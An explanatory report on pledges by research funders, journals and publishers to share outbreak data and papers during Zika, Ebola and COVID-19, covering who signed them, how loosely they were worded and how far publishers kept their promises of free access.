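# Pledges by research funders and journals to share data at the start of COVID-19

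## Why researchers held outbreak findings back before 2020

On 31 January 2020 the Wellcome Trust, a London foundation that funds health research, published a joint statement on the new coronavirus then spreading from China. In it, research funders, journals and other organisations promised to share papers, early findings and data on the outbreak rapidly and openly. In *From intent to impact*, an evaluation for Wellcome and two other funders, Chiarelli, Loffreda and colleagues (2022) counted 160 signatories. Nobody could enforce the statement. Much of it was not new, because Wellcome's staff had updated earlier statements from the 2016 Zika epidemic and a 2018 Ebola outbreak.

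The pledges raise the question of whether promising to act a certain way in a crisis changes what organisations do when one comes. Outside medicine, the companies that train the most capable AI models now face the same question, because they hold information that outsiders would need if a system caused serious harm. In medicine, the pledges were an attempt to undo habits that had grown up around the usual way of publishing research.

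### From grant to reader

A funder, typically a government agency or a charity, awards a grant to a researcher at a university, hospital or institute, and can attach conditions to the money. The researcher collects data, writes up the analysis as a manuscript and sends it to a journal, but must submit to only one at a time. *Overlapping Publications*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, explains that two journals might otherwise review the same work and both claim the right to publish it. An editor who is interested asks other specialists to scrutinise the manuscript, a process called peer review. This often leads to a request for further analysis or to a rejection, after which the researcher starts again at another journal.

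All this takes months. Among the Zika papers covered in *A systematic review and evaluation of Zika virus forecasting and prediction research*, the median time from submission to online publication was 93.5 days. Most of these predictions came out well after reported cases had peaked, when forecasts are of little use for planning a response. Most research on the 2003 epidemic of SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease, also came too late to guide the response. In *Anatomy of the Epidemiological Literature on the 2003 SARS Outbreaks*, Xing, Hejblum and colleagues (2010) found that less than a quarter of the papers appeared during the epidemic, while *Outbreaks of publications about emerging infectious diseases* cites the same study for a figure of only 7%.

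Publication doesn't make a paper available to everyone, either. Many journals are funded by subscriptions and keep their papers behind a paywall, so a doctor whose hospital does not subscribe must pay or go without. Open access papers are permanently free for anyone to read, under a licence that also allows reuse. In gold open access, the whole journal is open, and it often charges the author or the funder a fee. In hybrid open access, a subscription journal makes an individual paper open, usually for a fee. In green open access, the author places a copy in a public repository, sometimes after a delay that the publisher sets. A publisher can also make a paper free to read without granting a licence, which librarians call bronze open access, and can restore the paywall at any time.

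Well before 2020, researchers could share findings without waiting for a journal. They could post a manuscript on a server such as bioRxiv as a preprint, a public version that reviewers have not yet checked. They could also put the underlying data in a public repository, as geneticists do with GenBank, a database of genetic sequences. Johansson, Reich and colleagues (2018), in *Preprints*, matched preprints on Ebola and Zika with the journal articles that followed, and found that the preprints appeared a median of about 150 days earlier. But fewer than 5% of the journal articles on the two epidemics had a preprint.

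Researchers also rarely deposited their data. In *Sharing health research data*, Terry, Littler and Olliaro (2018) report on a review of 319 papers about the pathogens whose epidemic potential most worries the World Health Organization (WHO). Only 31% of the papers gave access to all their data, and 65% gave no information on how to find the data. Terry and colleagues concluded that the main barrier was cultural, in that researchers doubted sharing would benefit them.

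### What a researcher stood to lose

Grants and promotions depend on authorship, and the credit goes to whoever publishes first. GloPID-R, a network of funders of epidemic research, describes a culture of competition even within single institutions in its *Roadmap for Data Sharing in Public Health Emergencies* (2019). *Make Data Sharing Routine to Prepare for Public Health Emergencies* (Chretien, Rivers and Johansson, 2016) cites a US survey in which 28% of life scientists admitted to delaying publication by more than six months, to protect their priority or for other nontechnical reasons. Among respondents who had shared data, information or materials, 25% said that another scientist had then "scooped" them.

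These figures describe ordinary laboratory research. Chretien and colleagues concede that nobody knows why teams held back Ebola genomes for weeks or months. *Promotion of data sharing needs more than an emergency* raises the possibility that an outbreak makes researchers less willing to share, because data on it become more valuable to their careers.

Researchers also fear that competitors will publish from the data they release. Researchers in Brazil deposited Zika genomes in a public database, and another group used the sequences in a paper that came out two weeks later, without giving what the Brazilians considered proper credit. The field had no agreed standard for settling the dispute. In another survey that Chretien and colleagues cite, half of the researchers who had shared data received no credit in the resulting publication, or only a mention in the acknowledgements. The fear is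 stronger in poorer countries, where, as Terry and colleagues report, researchers expect better-equipped groups abroad to analyse their data first and leave them as mere "data exporters".

In 1969 Franz Ingelfinger, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that the journal would reject any manuscript that had already appeared elsewhere, a policy that became known as the Ingelfinger rule. Many other medical journals adopted it, according to Altman (1996) in *The Ingelfinger rule, embargoes, and journal peer review*. Critics complained that the rule restricted the flow of information, and defenders replied that findings released before peer review may be wrong. One of Ingelfinger's aims was to deter researchers from taking their results straight to the public, according to Resnik in *Electronic Preprints and the Ingelfinger Rule*. Later editors allowed exceptions, for instance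 for results presented at scientific meetings.

By the time of the West African Ebola epidemic, fear of the rule seems to have done more damage than the rule itself. In *How research data sharing can save lives*, Groves (2015), then head of research at *The BMJ*, called the fear "mostly unfounded" but still a big reason for withholding data. Researchers had to give WHO early data when a declared international emergency absolutely required it, and WHO passed the data on to governments. But because the researchers worried about their papers, neither they nor WHO made the data public. Many of those papers had not yet been written, because the people gathering the data in the field were too busy.

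Some of the reasons for holding data back were to protect patients. Doctors in an emergency often collect samples and records without the patient's consent to research, and Ebola survivors risked being shunned by neighbours who feared infection, as Yozwiak, Schaffner and Sabeti pointed out in *Nature* in February 2015. Removing names and other identifying details lowers that risk but makes the data somewhat less useful.

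Governments also have a claim to outbreak data, and it is often unclear whether the data belong to the state where the patients live or to the team that collected them. After the first cases of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2012, disputes over intellectual property hampered access to samples. In its *GloPID-R Principles for Data Sharing in PHE* (2017), GISAID, an initiative for sharing influenza data, traces its origin to a controversy over samples of H5N1 bird flu. Companies also restrict sharing. GloPID-R mentions non-disclosure agreements that limit what researchers can disclose, and firms that would rather not publicise a negative result.

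### Ebola and the WHO consultation

The Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 showed the harm that withholding findings could do. In June 2014 Yozwiak's group at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts sequenced 99 virus genomes from patients in Sierra Leone and uploaded them to GenBank at once. The sequences confirmed that the virus had spread there from Guinea. They also indicated that people were catching it from one another, not from bats or another carrier, and revealed where the virus was mutating, which matters for the design of tests and vaccines. Nobody made a new sequence public for the next three months, although laboratories had produced at least some in that time and thousands of samples had gone into researchers' freezers around the world.

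Other groups were more open. Modjarrad, Moorthy and colleagues, in *Developing Global Norms for Sharing Data and Results during Public Health Emergencies* (2016), credit open collaboration between teams on three continents for the unusual speed of two Ebola vaccine trials. But Whitty, Mundel and colleagues, who included Wellcome's director and the UK government's chief medical officer, wrote in *Providing incentives to share data early in health emergencies* (2015) that withholding had threatened the lives of communities and health workers. They called the withholders a minority and declined to name examples because they thought doing so would be invidious. Without examples, the claim of harm rests on their experience, though few people were better placed to judge.

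Whitty and colleagues proposed that journals publish research from an emergency only if the authors stated that they had shared their results with the responders as early as they could. This was stricter than anything that funders and journals later signed. Editors had set a similar condition before, when they refused to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Whitty and colleagues thought this had transformed what the public could learn about trials.

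WHO had by then held its own consultation, in Geneva on 1 and 2 September 2015, with scientists, editors, companies, funders and ministries from more than 20 countries. *Can Data Sharing Become the Path of Least Resistance?* (*PLOS Medicine* editors, 2016) lists *The BMJ*, the Nature journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the PLOS journals among those present. Groves, who attended, recalls that four editors drafted the key assurance that disclosure before publication "must not and will not prejudice journal publication".

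The participants also agreed that sharing was to be the default in an emergency, and that whoever held data would have to justify a refusal. Funders were to write the early release of interim trial results into their agreements. Everyone agreed that the usual 12 months between the end of a trial and disclosure should shrink greatly, but nobody specified by how much. Participants also worried that companies might turn shared data into products that the patients' own countries could not afford. Modjarrad and colleagues record that countries remained the "key arbiters" of data from their populations, so a government could still keep control of its data.

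The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) then backed the assurance for any emergency that WHO declares (Dye, Bartolomeos and colleagues, *Data sharing in public health emergencies*, 2016). In its current rules, ICMJE also encourages editors to favour authors who released crucial data without delay, but it warns that outside emergencies, posting a preprint may affect a journal's interest in the work. A researcher who finds an odd cluster of cases and doesn't know whether officials will declare an emergency therefore still has some reason to hesitate before sharing.

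### The Zika Statement

The next test came on 1 February 2016, when WHO declared an international emergency over a cluster of birth defects and neurological disorders in Brazil that doctors linked to the Zika virus. Eight days later Jeremy Farrar, Wellcome's director, emailed a draft statement to funders and journals and asked them to say by the following afternoon whether they would sign. Wellcome published the statement on 10 February with both operative clauses unchanged. Wellcome's *Global scientific community commits to sharing data on Zika* lists 33 signatories, including the US National Institutes of Health, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, *The Lancet* and Springer Nature.

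In one clause, journals pledged to make "all content concerning the Zika virus free to access" and assured authors that depositing data or a preprint for unrestricted use before submitting a paper would not pre-empt its publication. In the other, funders pledged to require researchers "undertaking work relevant to public health emergencies" to set up ways of sharing quality-checked interim and final data as rapidly and widely as possible, including with WHO.

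Wellcome presented the whole as a commitment for Zika and for future emergencies. The wording is less even than that:

- Free access covered Zika alone.
- The funders' clause named no disease, and so applied to later emergencies as well.
- The prior-release assurance named no disease either. Read literally it protected any preprint on any subject, although the text around it concerns international emergencies.

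The Zika Statement was only partly an advance commitment, meaning a promise made before a crisis about what the signer will do when one begins. When the next epidemic arrived, the funders that had signed already had obligations, and the journals had already agreed not to penalize researchers for releasing findings early. But no journal had promised to lift its paywall for a disease other than Zika.

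The clauses were loose in other ways. "Free to access" did not require an open licence or specify how long access would last. The funders promised to require "mechanisms" for sharing but set no deadline and did not say who would check. Médecins Sans Frontières and the disease-control agencies of the United States and China also signed, but neither clause placed any duty on organisations as collectors of outbreak data. Individual researchers, who held much of the data, did not sign. The journals left out the condition that Whitty and colleagues had proposed, so an author who had withheld urgent findings could still publish them in a signatory journal.

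### Another outbreak, and seven principles

In March 2016 GloPID-R set up a working group on data sharing. A year later, in *Progress in promoting data sharing in public health emergencies*, Littler, Boon and colleagues (2017) acknowledged that the Zika Statement had exposed the lack of a clear path to implementation. Littler, the lead author, had gathered the statement's signatures at Wellcome. The paper listed eight barriers, most of them familiar from Ebola. They included unequal funding, disputed ownership, lack of credit and the risk that releasing something wrong would damage a researcher's reputation.

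The journals' earlier promise of free access had ended with Zika, so they had to be asked again when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. Wellcome organised another statement. Its text, in GloPID-R's *Supporting Data Sharing Relevant to the Ebola Outbreak* (2018), closely follows the Zika Statement, except that the funders' clause covers only work relevant to that outbreak. The published list of signatories is much shorter, at 14, and includes fewer journals. *The Lancet*'s publishing group, PLOS and eLife signed again. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, the Science journals and Springer Nature, all signatories in 2016, are not on the list.

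GloPID-R meanwhile worked on data-sharing principles meant to apply beyond a single disease. It released a draft, *Data Sharing Principles* (2017), for comment in April 2017, and its 2019 roadmap lists seven principles: sharing should be timely, ethical, accessible, transparent, equitable and fair, and the data should be of good quality. Several of them address researchers' reasons for withholding data. The ethical principle recommends broad consent, by which patients agree to later uses of their data under stated conditions. Under the fairness principle, users must credit whoever supplied the data and respect the terms attached, so that benefits return to the communities the data came from. The equity principle rules out profit from sharing and allows charges only to recover costs. None of the seven principles sets a deadline or a penalty.

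Funders were slow to write such pledges into their grant terms. GloPID-R surveyed its 28 members in 2018, and of the 15 that replied, 12 had some policy on data sharing but only 6 had terms for rapid sharing in an emergency. These figures do not measure compliance with the Zika Statement, since some members had never signed it. The European Commission, for example, is not on the 2016 list of signatories, yet it had the strictest rule GloPID-R found, which required data to be released within one month.

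All the funders with rapid-sharing terms had tied them to a public health emergency, and none had defined well what would trigger them. GloPID-R also thought the threshold was too high, because data released early in an outbreak might keep it from becoming an emergency. It recommended that funders consider requiring rapid sharing for all research on outbreaks of new pathogens, whether or not anyone had declared an emergency. WHO declared one over the new coronavirus on 30 January 2020, and Wellcome published the Joint Statement the next day.

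## What the January 2020 statement promised and who signed it

Wellcome could publish the Joint Statement a day after WHO's declaration because its staff adapted the Zika and Ebola statements. They sent the draft to organisations that had signed in 2016. Most replied favourably, and a few suggested wording changes. Only one organisation that Wellcome approached declined to sign, and Chiarelli and colleagues do not name it in their account of the drafting.

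The outbreak still looked containable. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) gives 7,711 confirmed cases in China and 83 in 18 other countries. WHO also reminded governments that the regulations, a binding international agreement, required them to share information with it. Funders and journals had no such legal duty, so Wellcome could only ask them for voluntary commitments.

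Interviewees told Chiarelli and colleagues that the statement's timing mattered a good deal. They said that if it had come later, organisations might have joined another initiative or made their own decisions. Several rival initiatives appeared that spring, including a pledge by companies to let others use their intellectual property free of charge during the pandemic.

The list of signatories grew for months. When the statement was published, Research Professional News' *Research organisations commit to data-sharing drive, as respiratory virus continues to spread* reported more than 50 signatories. An early copy from Luxembourg's national research fund, FNR's *Joint statement*, lists 59 names but not Elsevier or Springer Nature, two of the largest academic publishers. Springer Nature announced that it had signed on 31 January, in *Springer Nature response to novel coronavirus, 2019-nCoV*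 (2020). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 117 signatories in a brief that May. An organisation only had to email Wellcome to say it supported the principles, so the final 160 signatories include some that had little research to release.

### The five promises

The signatories called on "researchers, journals and funders" to share findings and data rapidly and openly, and made five commitments of their own. The full text is in Wellcome's *Sharing research data and findings relevant to the novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak*.

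| What was to happen | Who would have to act | By when | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers on the outbreak become open access, or at least free to read | Publishers, and whoever pays any open access fee | Immediately | Permanently if open access; otherwise at least "for the duration of the outbreak" |
| WHO receives research findings | Journals, with the author's knowledge | Immediately on submission | Not stated |
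| Findings appear as preprints, or on a platform that publishes before peer review, with a clear statement on the underlying data | Not stated; in practice, authors | Before journal publication | Not stated |
| Researchers share interim and final data, with their protocols and standards | Researchers | "As rapidly and widely as possible" | Not stated |
| Authors know that early sharing will not prevent publication | Journals | Not stated | Not stated |

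On access to papers, the signatories aimed higher than in 2016 by putting open access first. But a publisher could also comply by making papers free to read "at least" until the outbreak ended, and then restoring the paywall. The drafters did not define the end of the outbreak or tie it to any event, such as WHO ending its emergency, which might happen while the virus was still spreading. A publisher that depends on subscriptions has an obvious reason not to keep papers free for longer than the minimum. The drafters also did not define which papers were "relevant to the outbreak". An older study of SARS might be as useful to a doctor as a new one on COVID-19.

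The promise to inform WHO was new, and it was the most exact of the five because it specified who would send the findings, to whom and when. Judging by how long Zika papers had taken to be published, WHO could receive findings about three months earlier. Authors had to know that the journal was passing on their work, but the text does not mention their consent. It also does not cover what WHO could do with the findings, so this route alone would not get them to other researchers. *Data sharing for novel coronavirus (COVID-19)*, by four WHO scientists (Moorthy, Henao Restrepo and colleagues, 2020), explains that the organisation was interested because decision-makers rely on what journals publish and on the accompanying data. Its example is the release of the virus's genome, which let laboratories develop accurate tests early in the emergency. However, that release was public, so it supports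 openness in general more than a private channel to WHO.

Journals that signed the Zika Statement promised not to penalise authors for posting preprints. The 2020 signatories went further and promised to help make sure that authors posted them. Chiarelli and colleagues think that fully meeting this commitment would ideally have required a mandate, which funders could write into their grants or journals could make a condition of acceptance. The deadline was also weak, because an author could meet it by posting a preprint the day before the journal article came out. Preprints had to come with a clear statement on the availability of the data, but an author could meet this requirement by stating that the data were unavailable.

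The data promise comes from the funders' clause of 2016, in which funders said they would "require" researchers to set up ways of sharing. The Joint Statement drops the word "require" and says only that researchers share their data, although individual researchers did not sign it. Wellcome's staff also removed the condition that data be "quality-assured", which favours faster sharing, and added protocols and standards, which scientists need to interpret someone else's data. Wellcome's *Statement on data sharing in public health emergencies*, the Zika text, had made sharing subject to safeguards for patients and research participants. The 2020 text includes these safeguards only through a general reference to the 2016 principles.

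The last of the five promises repeated the prior-release assurance, which journals could keep with little effort and without anyone's help. The new wording, that authors "are clear" about the assurance, made it partly a promise to publicize it. This was sensible because authors still feared the Ingelfinger rule after much of its enforcement had ended. The assurance covered only "these journals", meaning the signatories, so an author who hoped to publish in another journal still had to find out what its editors would accept.

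### "Work together to help ensure"

The Joint Statement covered more kinds of sharing than the 2016 Zika Statement but bound each signatory less tightly. All five of its promises follow the words "we commit to work together to help ensure". The Zika Statement used the wording "journal signatories will make" and "funder signatories will require", so a reader who found a Zika paper behind a signatory's paywall knew which organisation had broken its promise. A publisher with a paywalled COVID-19 paper could reply that it had promised only to help, jointly with the other signatories.

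Some of the older duties may still have applied, because the signatories also affirmed "the commitment to the principles" of 2016. That is a weak basis for holding a funder to its earlier promise, since a principle of openness is much vaguer than a promise to require something of grant-holders.

Chiarelli and colleagues point out that the loose wording kept the statement short and let organisations with little experience of open research sign. They see the statement as an effort to encourage openness rather than set up formal monitoring. But the wording also left some signatories unsure what to do. A university, for instance, knows little about what its researchers submit to journals, and might wonder how to help get those findings to WHO. Chiarelli and colleagues recommend that future statements include guidance for each type of organisation and measures of success, though they accept that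 specific targets may put some organisations off signing.

Outside accounts described the pledge as firmer than it was. Research Professional News reported that all peer-reviewed papers on the virus "will be made open access" and that journals "will pass papers" to WHO. The OECD described the signatories as committing "to provide immediate open access", but they had committed only to help ensure either open access or free reading.

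### The 160 signatories

Chiarelli and colleagues sorted the signatories by type:

- 40 publishers and journals, including the five largest publishers (Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley)
- 29 research funders
- 14 learned societies and their publishers
- 13 research organisations, such as the Institut Pasteur and the Broad Institute
- 5 preprint servers: arXiv, bioRxiv, medRxiv, Research Square and SSRN
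- 59 others, among them government departments, charities, companies, public health agencies and universities

The list of signatories was strongest in journals and publishers, where the earlier lists had been weak. The leading journals and publishers missing from the 2018 list signed again, and they were joined by Elsevier, Wiley and Taylor & Francis, none of which had signed the Zika Statement as a company. Together, these publishers controlled access to a large part of the medical literature.

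Only eight universities signed as individual institutions, although universities employ many of the researchers whose data the statement covered. Chiarelli and colleagues suggest that research organisations in general may have stayed away because the text addressed only "researchers, journals and funders".

Fourteen of the 57 organisations on the final Zika list are also missing from the COVID-19 list, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the US National Science Foundation, Germany's main research funder (the DFG), the Brazilian institute Fiocruz and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Only one organisation refused Wellcome outright, so most of the 14 either never replied or never received an invitation. Of the other 43, 40 appear under their own names, and UK Research and Innovation signed in place of the three British research councils of which it is the parent body.

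Chiarelli and colleagues count four pharmaceutical companies among the signatories, namely Johnson & Johnson, Merck Research Laboratories, Takeda and Certara. The first three were among the 59 names on the early list. Four biotechnology firms also signed. Pfizer, BioNTech, Moderna and AstraZeneca did not sign; they went on to produce the most widely used vaccines in Europe and North America. It is unclear what a drug company committed to by signing. Read literally, the promise about interim and final data covers the results of a company's own trials, but the drafters wrote nothing about commercial secrets or patents, and a company that withheld results could point out that the statement was addressed to others.

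The Chinese Centre for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), which had signed in 2016, was on the early list again in 2020. It held some of the most valuable data in the world at the time. The day before the Joint Statement appeared, the WHO committee had praised China for quickly identifying the virus and sharing its genetic sequence. On 24 February, a China CDC laboratory issued an internal notice introducing new approval procedures for publications, citing instructions from President Xi Jinping. The Associated Press, which obtained the notice, found that others had ordered the agency's staff not to share any coronavirus data or specimens with outsiders. In early March, China's cabinet put all COVID-19 publications by the country's universities, companies and research institutions under a central task force.

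These details come from leaked documents and dozens of interviews, which Kang, Cheng and McNeil (2020) describe at length in *China clamps down in hidden hunt for coronavirus origins*. The ministries responsible for the research did not respond to their questions. If the documents are genuine, the orders contradicted what China CDC had signed. The people who signed may have meant it, but a state agency cannot keep a promise that its government overrules. The same limit applied to several other signatories that were also government bodies.

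### Why organisations signed

Chiarelli and colleagues surveyed all 160 signatories for their evaluation and received 55 replies. Respondents could tick several reasons for signing. The most common, at 87%, was that the statement fitted their other efforts on COVID-19. Of the respondents, 57% said it helped them show alignment with peer organisations, and 45% said it was a useful focal point for discussing open research. Smaller shares ticked political pressure or the need to justify their response to people inside or outside the organisation. A handful wrote that signing was simply "the right thing to do", and one interviewee called the statement "preaching to the choir".

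Two thirds of the signatories did not answer the survey, and those that took the pledge seriously were probably more likely to reply. People also tend to remember their motives as better than they were. If anything, such a survey would probably exaggerate how much the statement had demanded, yet most respondents reported that it asked for things they already favoured. Some had begun responding to the outbreak before they signed.

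The second reason, alignment with peers, depends on others knowing that an organisation signed. Wellcome encouraged signatories to announce that they had signed but did not require it, and 11% of respondents told nobody, inside or outside the organisation. For the rest, signing brought some good publicity and an association with a prestigious foundation. Several publicly called it "the Wellcome statement", and Chiarelli and colleagues suspect that a less well-known organiser would have attracted fewer signatories.

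The signatures still had some value. A publisher that opens its papers alone puts itself at a disadvantage to its competitors, and is likely to find the decision easier when the other large publishers have announced the same. A manager who wants to change a policy can also point to a public commitment. But if signing required little of most organisations, the length of the list is weak evidence of what they would do when sharing required more of them.

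### An old text and a new promise

Like the Zika Statement, the Joint Statement was only partly an advance commitment, because Wellcome published it after the crisis had begun but before scientists had written most of the research it covered. Two of its five promises, on data and prior release, repeated obligations already held by the organisations that signed the Zika Statement in 2016. The other three, on preprints, WHO and access to papers, were new to them. For the roughly three quarters of signatories that had not signed the Zika Statement, all five were new.

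The 2016 text gave Wellcome a draft and a list of people to send it to. That probably saved days or weeks of negotiation while cases were multiplying, and it may have been the greatest practical benefit of promising in advance.

The signatories also wrote that they "intend to apply the principles of this statement to similar outbreaks in the future", where sharing data widely and rapidly would bring a significant public health benefit. Wellcome had already said in its 2018 Ebola statement, in almost the same words, that it expected the principles to apply to similar outbreaks. The signatories stated only an intention, which is weaker than a commitment, and each could decide for itself whether an outbreak was similar and whether the benefit was significant.

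The sentence was first tested in 2022, when WHO declared an emergency over monkeypox. Despite what they had signed, publishers did not automatically open their papers, and science leaders from several governments appealed to them in an open letter, published in the White House's *A call for public access to monkeypox-related research and data* (2022). Research Professional News' *Publishers told rapid sharing of results is “critical component” of international response* reported that the letter urged publishers "to voluntarily agree" to make their papers on the virus immediately accessible. cOAlition S, a group of research funders that campaigns for open access, remarked in *Monkeypox and open access* (2022) that "to ask on four occasions looks like carelessness", counting the letter as the fourth such appeal in less than seven years.

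The letter's organisers went further than the Joint Statement in one respect, asking for the papers to be placed in public repositories, where a publisher could not later withdraw access. They would have had to request that in any case. But the statement's signatories had already said they intended to apply principles that included free access to the papers.

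## How publishers removed paywalls, and for how long

Publishers could keep the first promise in the Joint Statement, free access to papers, largely without authors' help because they held the papers and controlled the websites. By April 2021, about 90% of peer-reviewed COVID-19 papers were free to read. But the largest publishers opened many of their papers without granting a lasting licence, and some publishers withdrew access after the emergency ended.

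### Finding and opening the papers

Publishers first had to find their COVID-19 papers. This took substantial work at a company like Springer Nature, which has more than 3,000 journals, because research on the pandemic appeared in social science journals as well as medical ones. Chiarelli and colleagues found that publishers large and small had to design new procedures, such as adding tags or keywords to their manuscript-tracking software. Some also used the tags to fill a COVID-19 portal, a website that collected the publisher's material on the disease. Chiarelli and colleagues list eleven signatories with such portals, including the five largest publishers.

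The portals also held older research. In Wellcome's March 2020 press release, *Publishers make coronavirus (COVID-19) content freely available and reusable*, Elsevier's chief executive said the company's portal had more than 19,500 articles. Doctors had known of the disease for less than three months, so most of these articles must have been about earlier coronaviruses or other related subjects.

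Publishers' next steps depended on how they earned their money. Waltman, Pinfield and colleagues (2021) collected accounts from five publishers in *Scholarly Communication in Times of Crisis*. Three of them (eLife, PLOS and Hindawi) had no paywalls to remove because they publish all their research under an open licence. Hindawi instead waived its author fees on COVID-19 research for the first 12 months of the pandemic, and Sage also offered waivers. The Joint Statement did not ask for waivers, but they helped researchers who had no grant to pay the fee.

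The Royal Society, which also sells subscriptions, put all its new COVID-19 papers under an open licence. Springer Nature removed the paywall on its journals' websites for papers that were not already open access, without giving them an open licence or charging the authors. Both publishers' papers were free to read at the time, but only Springer Nature could later restore the paywall.

Some of this would have happened without the Joint Statement. Elsevier and Springer Nature launched their COVID-19 pages in January 2020. STM, the publishers' trade association, contacted its members about free access on 30 January, the day before Wellcome published the statement. STM's *Coronavirus (Covid-2019)* reports that publishers opened more than 32,000 articles, chapters and other items over the following days and weeks.

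### The science advisers' letter

A doctor could now read a paper on the publisher's website. Researchers also wanted to use text mining, in which software looks for patterns across thousands of papers, such as every mention of a drug alongside a symptom. This was harder because the papers were on dozens of sites in different formats, and permission to read a paper does not normally include permission to copy it in bulk for text mining.

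On 13 March 2020 the science advisers of a dozen countries, including the United States, asked publishers to go further and place their coronavirus papers, and any available data behind them, in PubMed Central and other public repositories. PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers run by the US National Library of Medicine, then held nearly 6 million articles. In their letter, included in the Government of Canada's *Call for Open Access to COVID-19 Publications*, the advisers also asked for the papers in a format that both people and machines could read, with the rights that text mining requires.

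Like the Joint Statement, the letter was voluntary, but compliance was much easier to check. The letter was addressed only to publishers and specified where the papers should go, so anyone could look up whether a given paper was there.

Elsevier agreed the same day. Wellcome, working with the White House and the National Library of Medicine, then contacted the signatories of the Joint Statement. Wellcome lists 43 publishers and journals that agreed, including the five largest publishers. The statement, published six weeks earlier, gave the organisers of this more demanding request a list of people who had already agreed to something similar.

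### PubMed Central and CORD-19

The National Library of Medicine relaxed its usual rules to get the papers quickly. Publishers normally need a formal agreement before they can deposit papers in PubMed Central. For COVID-19, the library also accepted papers from publishers without one, and it accepted a PDF alone if the publisher had not yet produced other formats. Publishers decided which articles to deposit, according to the National Library of Medicine's *PMC COVID-19 Collection FAQ*, so they could take part and still hold back some relevant papers. Some also sent older work on SARS and MERS.

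The collection had passed 100,000 articles by December 2020, as Price (2020) reported in *National Library of Medicine: The COVID-19 Initiative in PubMed Central Reaches 100K Articles*. By June 2023, more than 50 publishers and societies had supplied over 350,000 articles.

The National Library of Medicine's *PMC COVID-19 Collection* describes two kinds of licence. About a third of the articles had a Creative Commons licence, a standard open licence that the publisher cannot revoke, so these will stay in the archive permanently. Publishers deposited the rest, well over 200,000 articles, under custom terms that allowed access or reuse only while the public health emergency lasted. Both kinds permitted text mining during the emergency. Unlike the Joint Statement, the custom terms tied the end of access to an official event.

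The best-known product of the arrangement was CORD-19, the COVID-19 Open Research Dataset. The Allen Institute for AI built it with several partners, and it contained the full text of a very large number of coronavirus papers in a form that software could process. The dataset drew on the deposits in PubMed Central, according to SPARC (2020), a coalition that campaigns for open access. Jerry Sheehan of the National Library of Medicine told SPARC that, to be most useful, the papers had to be open, in one place and in a standard format.

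Many manuscripts in CORD-19's standard format had lost their section headings. Vignola-Gagné, Campbell and colleagues (2022) had planned to use CORD-19 as their main source of text for *Understanding the impact of the COVID-19 open sharing statement*, the statistical annex to the evaluation by Chiarelli and colleagues. They dropped the plan early on because it was hard to find the passages on funding and data without the headings. This was probably a smaller problem for people studying the virus than for people studying how scientists publish.

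### How many papers became free

Waltman and colleagues, working with the Research on Research Institute, identified about 150,000 peer-reviewed COVID-19 papers and other outputs from January 2020 to April 2021, and found that about 90% were openly or freely accessible. They concluded that the signatories had largely fulfilled this promise. Chiarelli and colleagues reported in 2022 on about 160,000 journal publications up to October 2021. Of these, 86% were accessible, with 46% open access and a further 40% free to read.

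Neither count is fully independent of the publishers. Several of Waltman's co-authors worked for publishers that had signed the Joint Statement, and Science-Metrix, which did the counting for Chiarelli and colleagues, belongs to Elsevier. But both groups relied on Unpaywall, a public database of free copies of papers, and Science-Metrix released its data and code. The two totals are also close, considering that the groups drew their papers from different databases. For these reasons, neither count is likely to be badly wrong.

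Chiarelli and colleagues also found that 92% of COVID-19 papers in signatory journals were free in one way or another, against 82% of papers that had no signatory as publisher, funder or author's institution. The gap is real but calls for some caution, because Science-Metrix could classify only 37% of the papers. It had no funding information for most of the others, so it could not rule out that a signatory had paid for the research.

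The 92% is also less than the signatories had promised, since they had pledged to help make "all" relevant papers free. The remaining 8% is about 4,000 papers in signatory journals. Some may have been missed in tagging, and others may have been free for a time but closed again before the count.

### Why the largest publishers chose free reading

The annex breaks the totals down by type of access, and the difference between large and small publishers is striking.

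| Type of access to COVID-19 papers, 2020–2021 | No signatory involved | All signatory journals | Signatory journals outside the five largest publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold open access | 57.8% | 37.5% | 65.5% |
| Hybrid open access | 5.6% | 11.9% | 7.0% |
| Free to read on the publisher's site, no open licence | 14.3% | 35.2% | 6.6% |
| Free through a repository | 4.9% | 7.1% | 15.5% |
| All free access | 82.4% | 91.8% | 94.6% |

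Source: Vignola-Gagné and colleagues

Across all signatory journals, 35% of COVID-19 papers were free to read without an open licence. Without the five largest publishers, the share was 7%. Those five published about two thirds of the papers, so nearly half of their COVID-19 papers must have been free to read without an open licence, and only about a quarter in gold open access journals.

The main reason is the kind of journal they own. Many of the smaller signatories, such as PLOS and eLife, publish only open access journals, so their COVID-19 papers were open from the start. The five largest also have open access journals, but they publish much of their work in subscription journals. They could have made the COVID-19 papers in those journals open access and waived the usual fee, as the Royal Society's example suggests, but doing so for tens of thousands of papers would have been expensive,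 and they would have permanently lost control of the papers.

Making papers free to read cost publishers far less than making them open access, and the Joint Statement allowed it. It also suited papers from ten years earlier, for which nobody was going to pay an open-access fee.

The pandemic made this kind of access much more common. Vignola-Gagné and colleagues compared COVID-19 papers with papers on other respiratory viruses from 2018 and 2019. Among signatory publications, the share that was free to read without an open licence rose from 17% to 35%, while the share in gold open access journals hardly changed. The Joint Statement may or may not have caused the shift, but it gave publishers no reason to prefer gold open access, which is more lasting.

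Signatory journals had a larger share of free papers during the emergency, but more of that access depended on publishers choosing to keep papers free. If publishers had eventually closed every paper that was merely free to read on their sites, and readers had no other copy, the free share would have fallen from 92% to 57% in signatory journals and from 82% to 68% among non-signatory papers.

### What happened when the emergency ended

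Many people expected the paywalls to return. Robert Terry, a research manager at WHO, warned a European Commission conference during the pandemic that much of the material "will go back behind the paywall", according to Research Professional News' *Removal of paywalls on scientific research risks turning into “fashion of the year”*. Many publishers had already said publicly that free access would last only as long as the pandemic.

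Chiarelli and colleagues noted in June 2022 that some publishers had already put free papers back behind paywalls, and they expected most of the other papers to follow. cOAlition S called the early closures "disappointing and worrying" because the pandemic was still going on, but it did not name the publishers. Any that had signed the Joint Statement had fallen short of even its minimum commitment, though they could have disputed when the outbreak ended.

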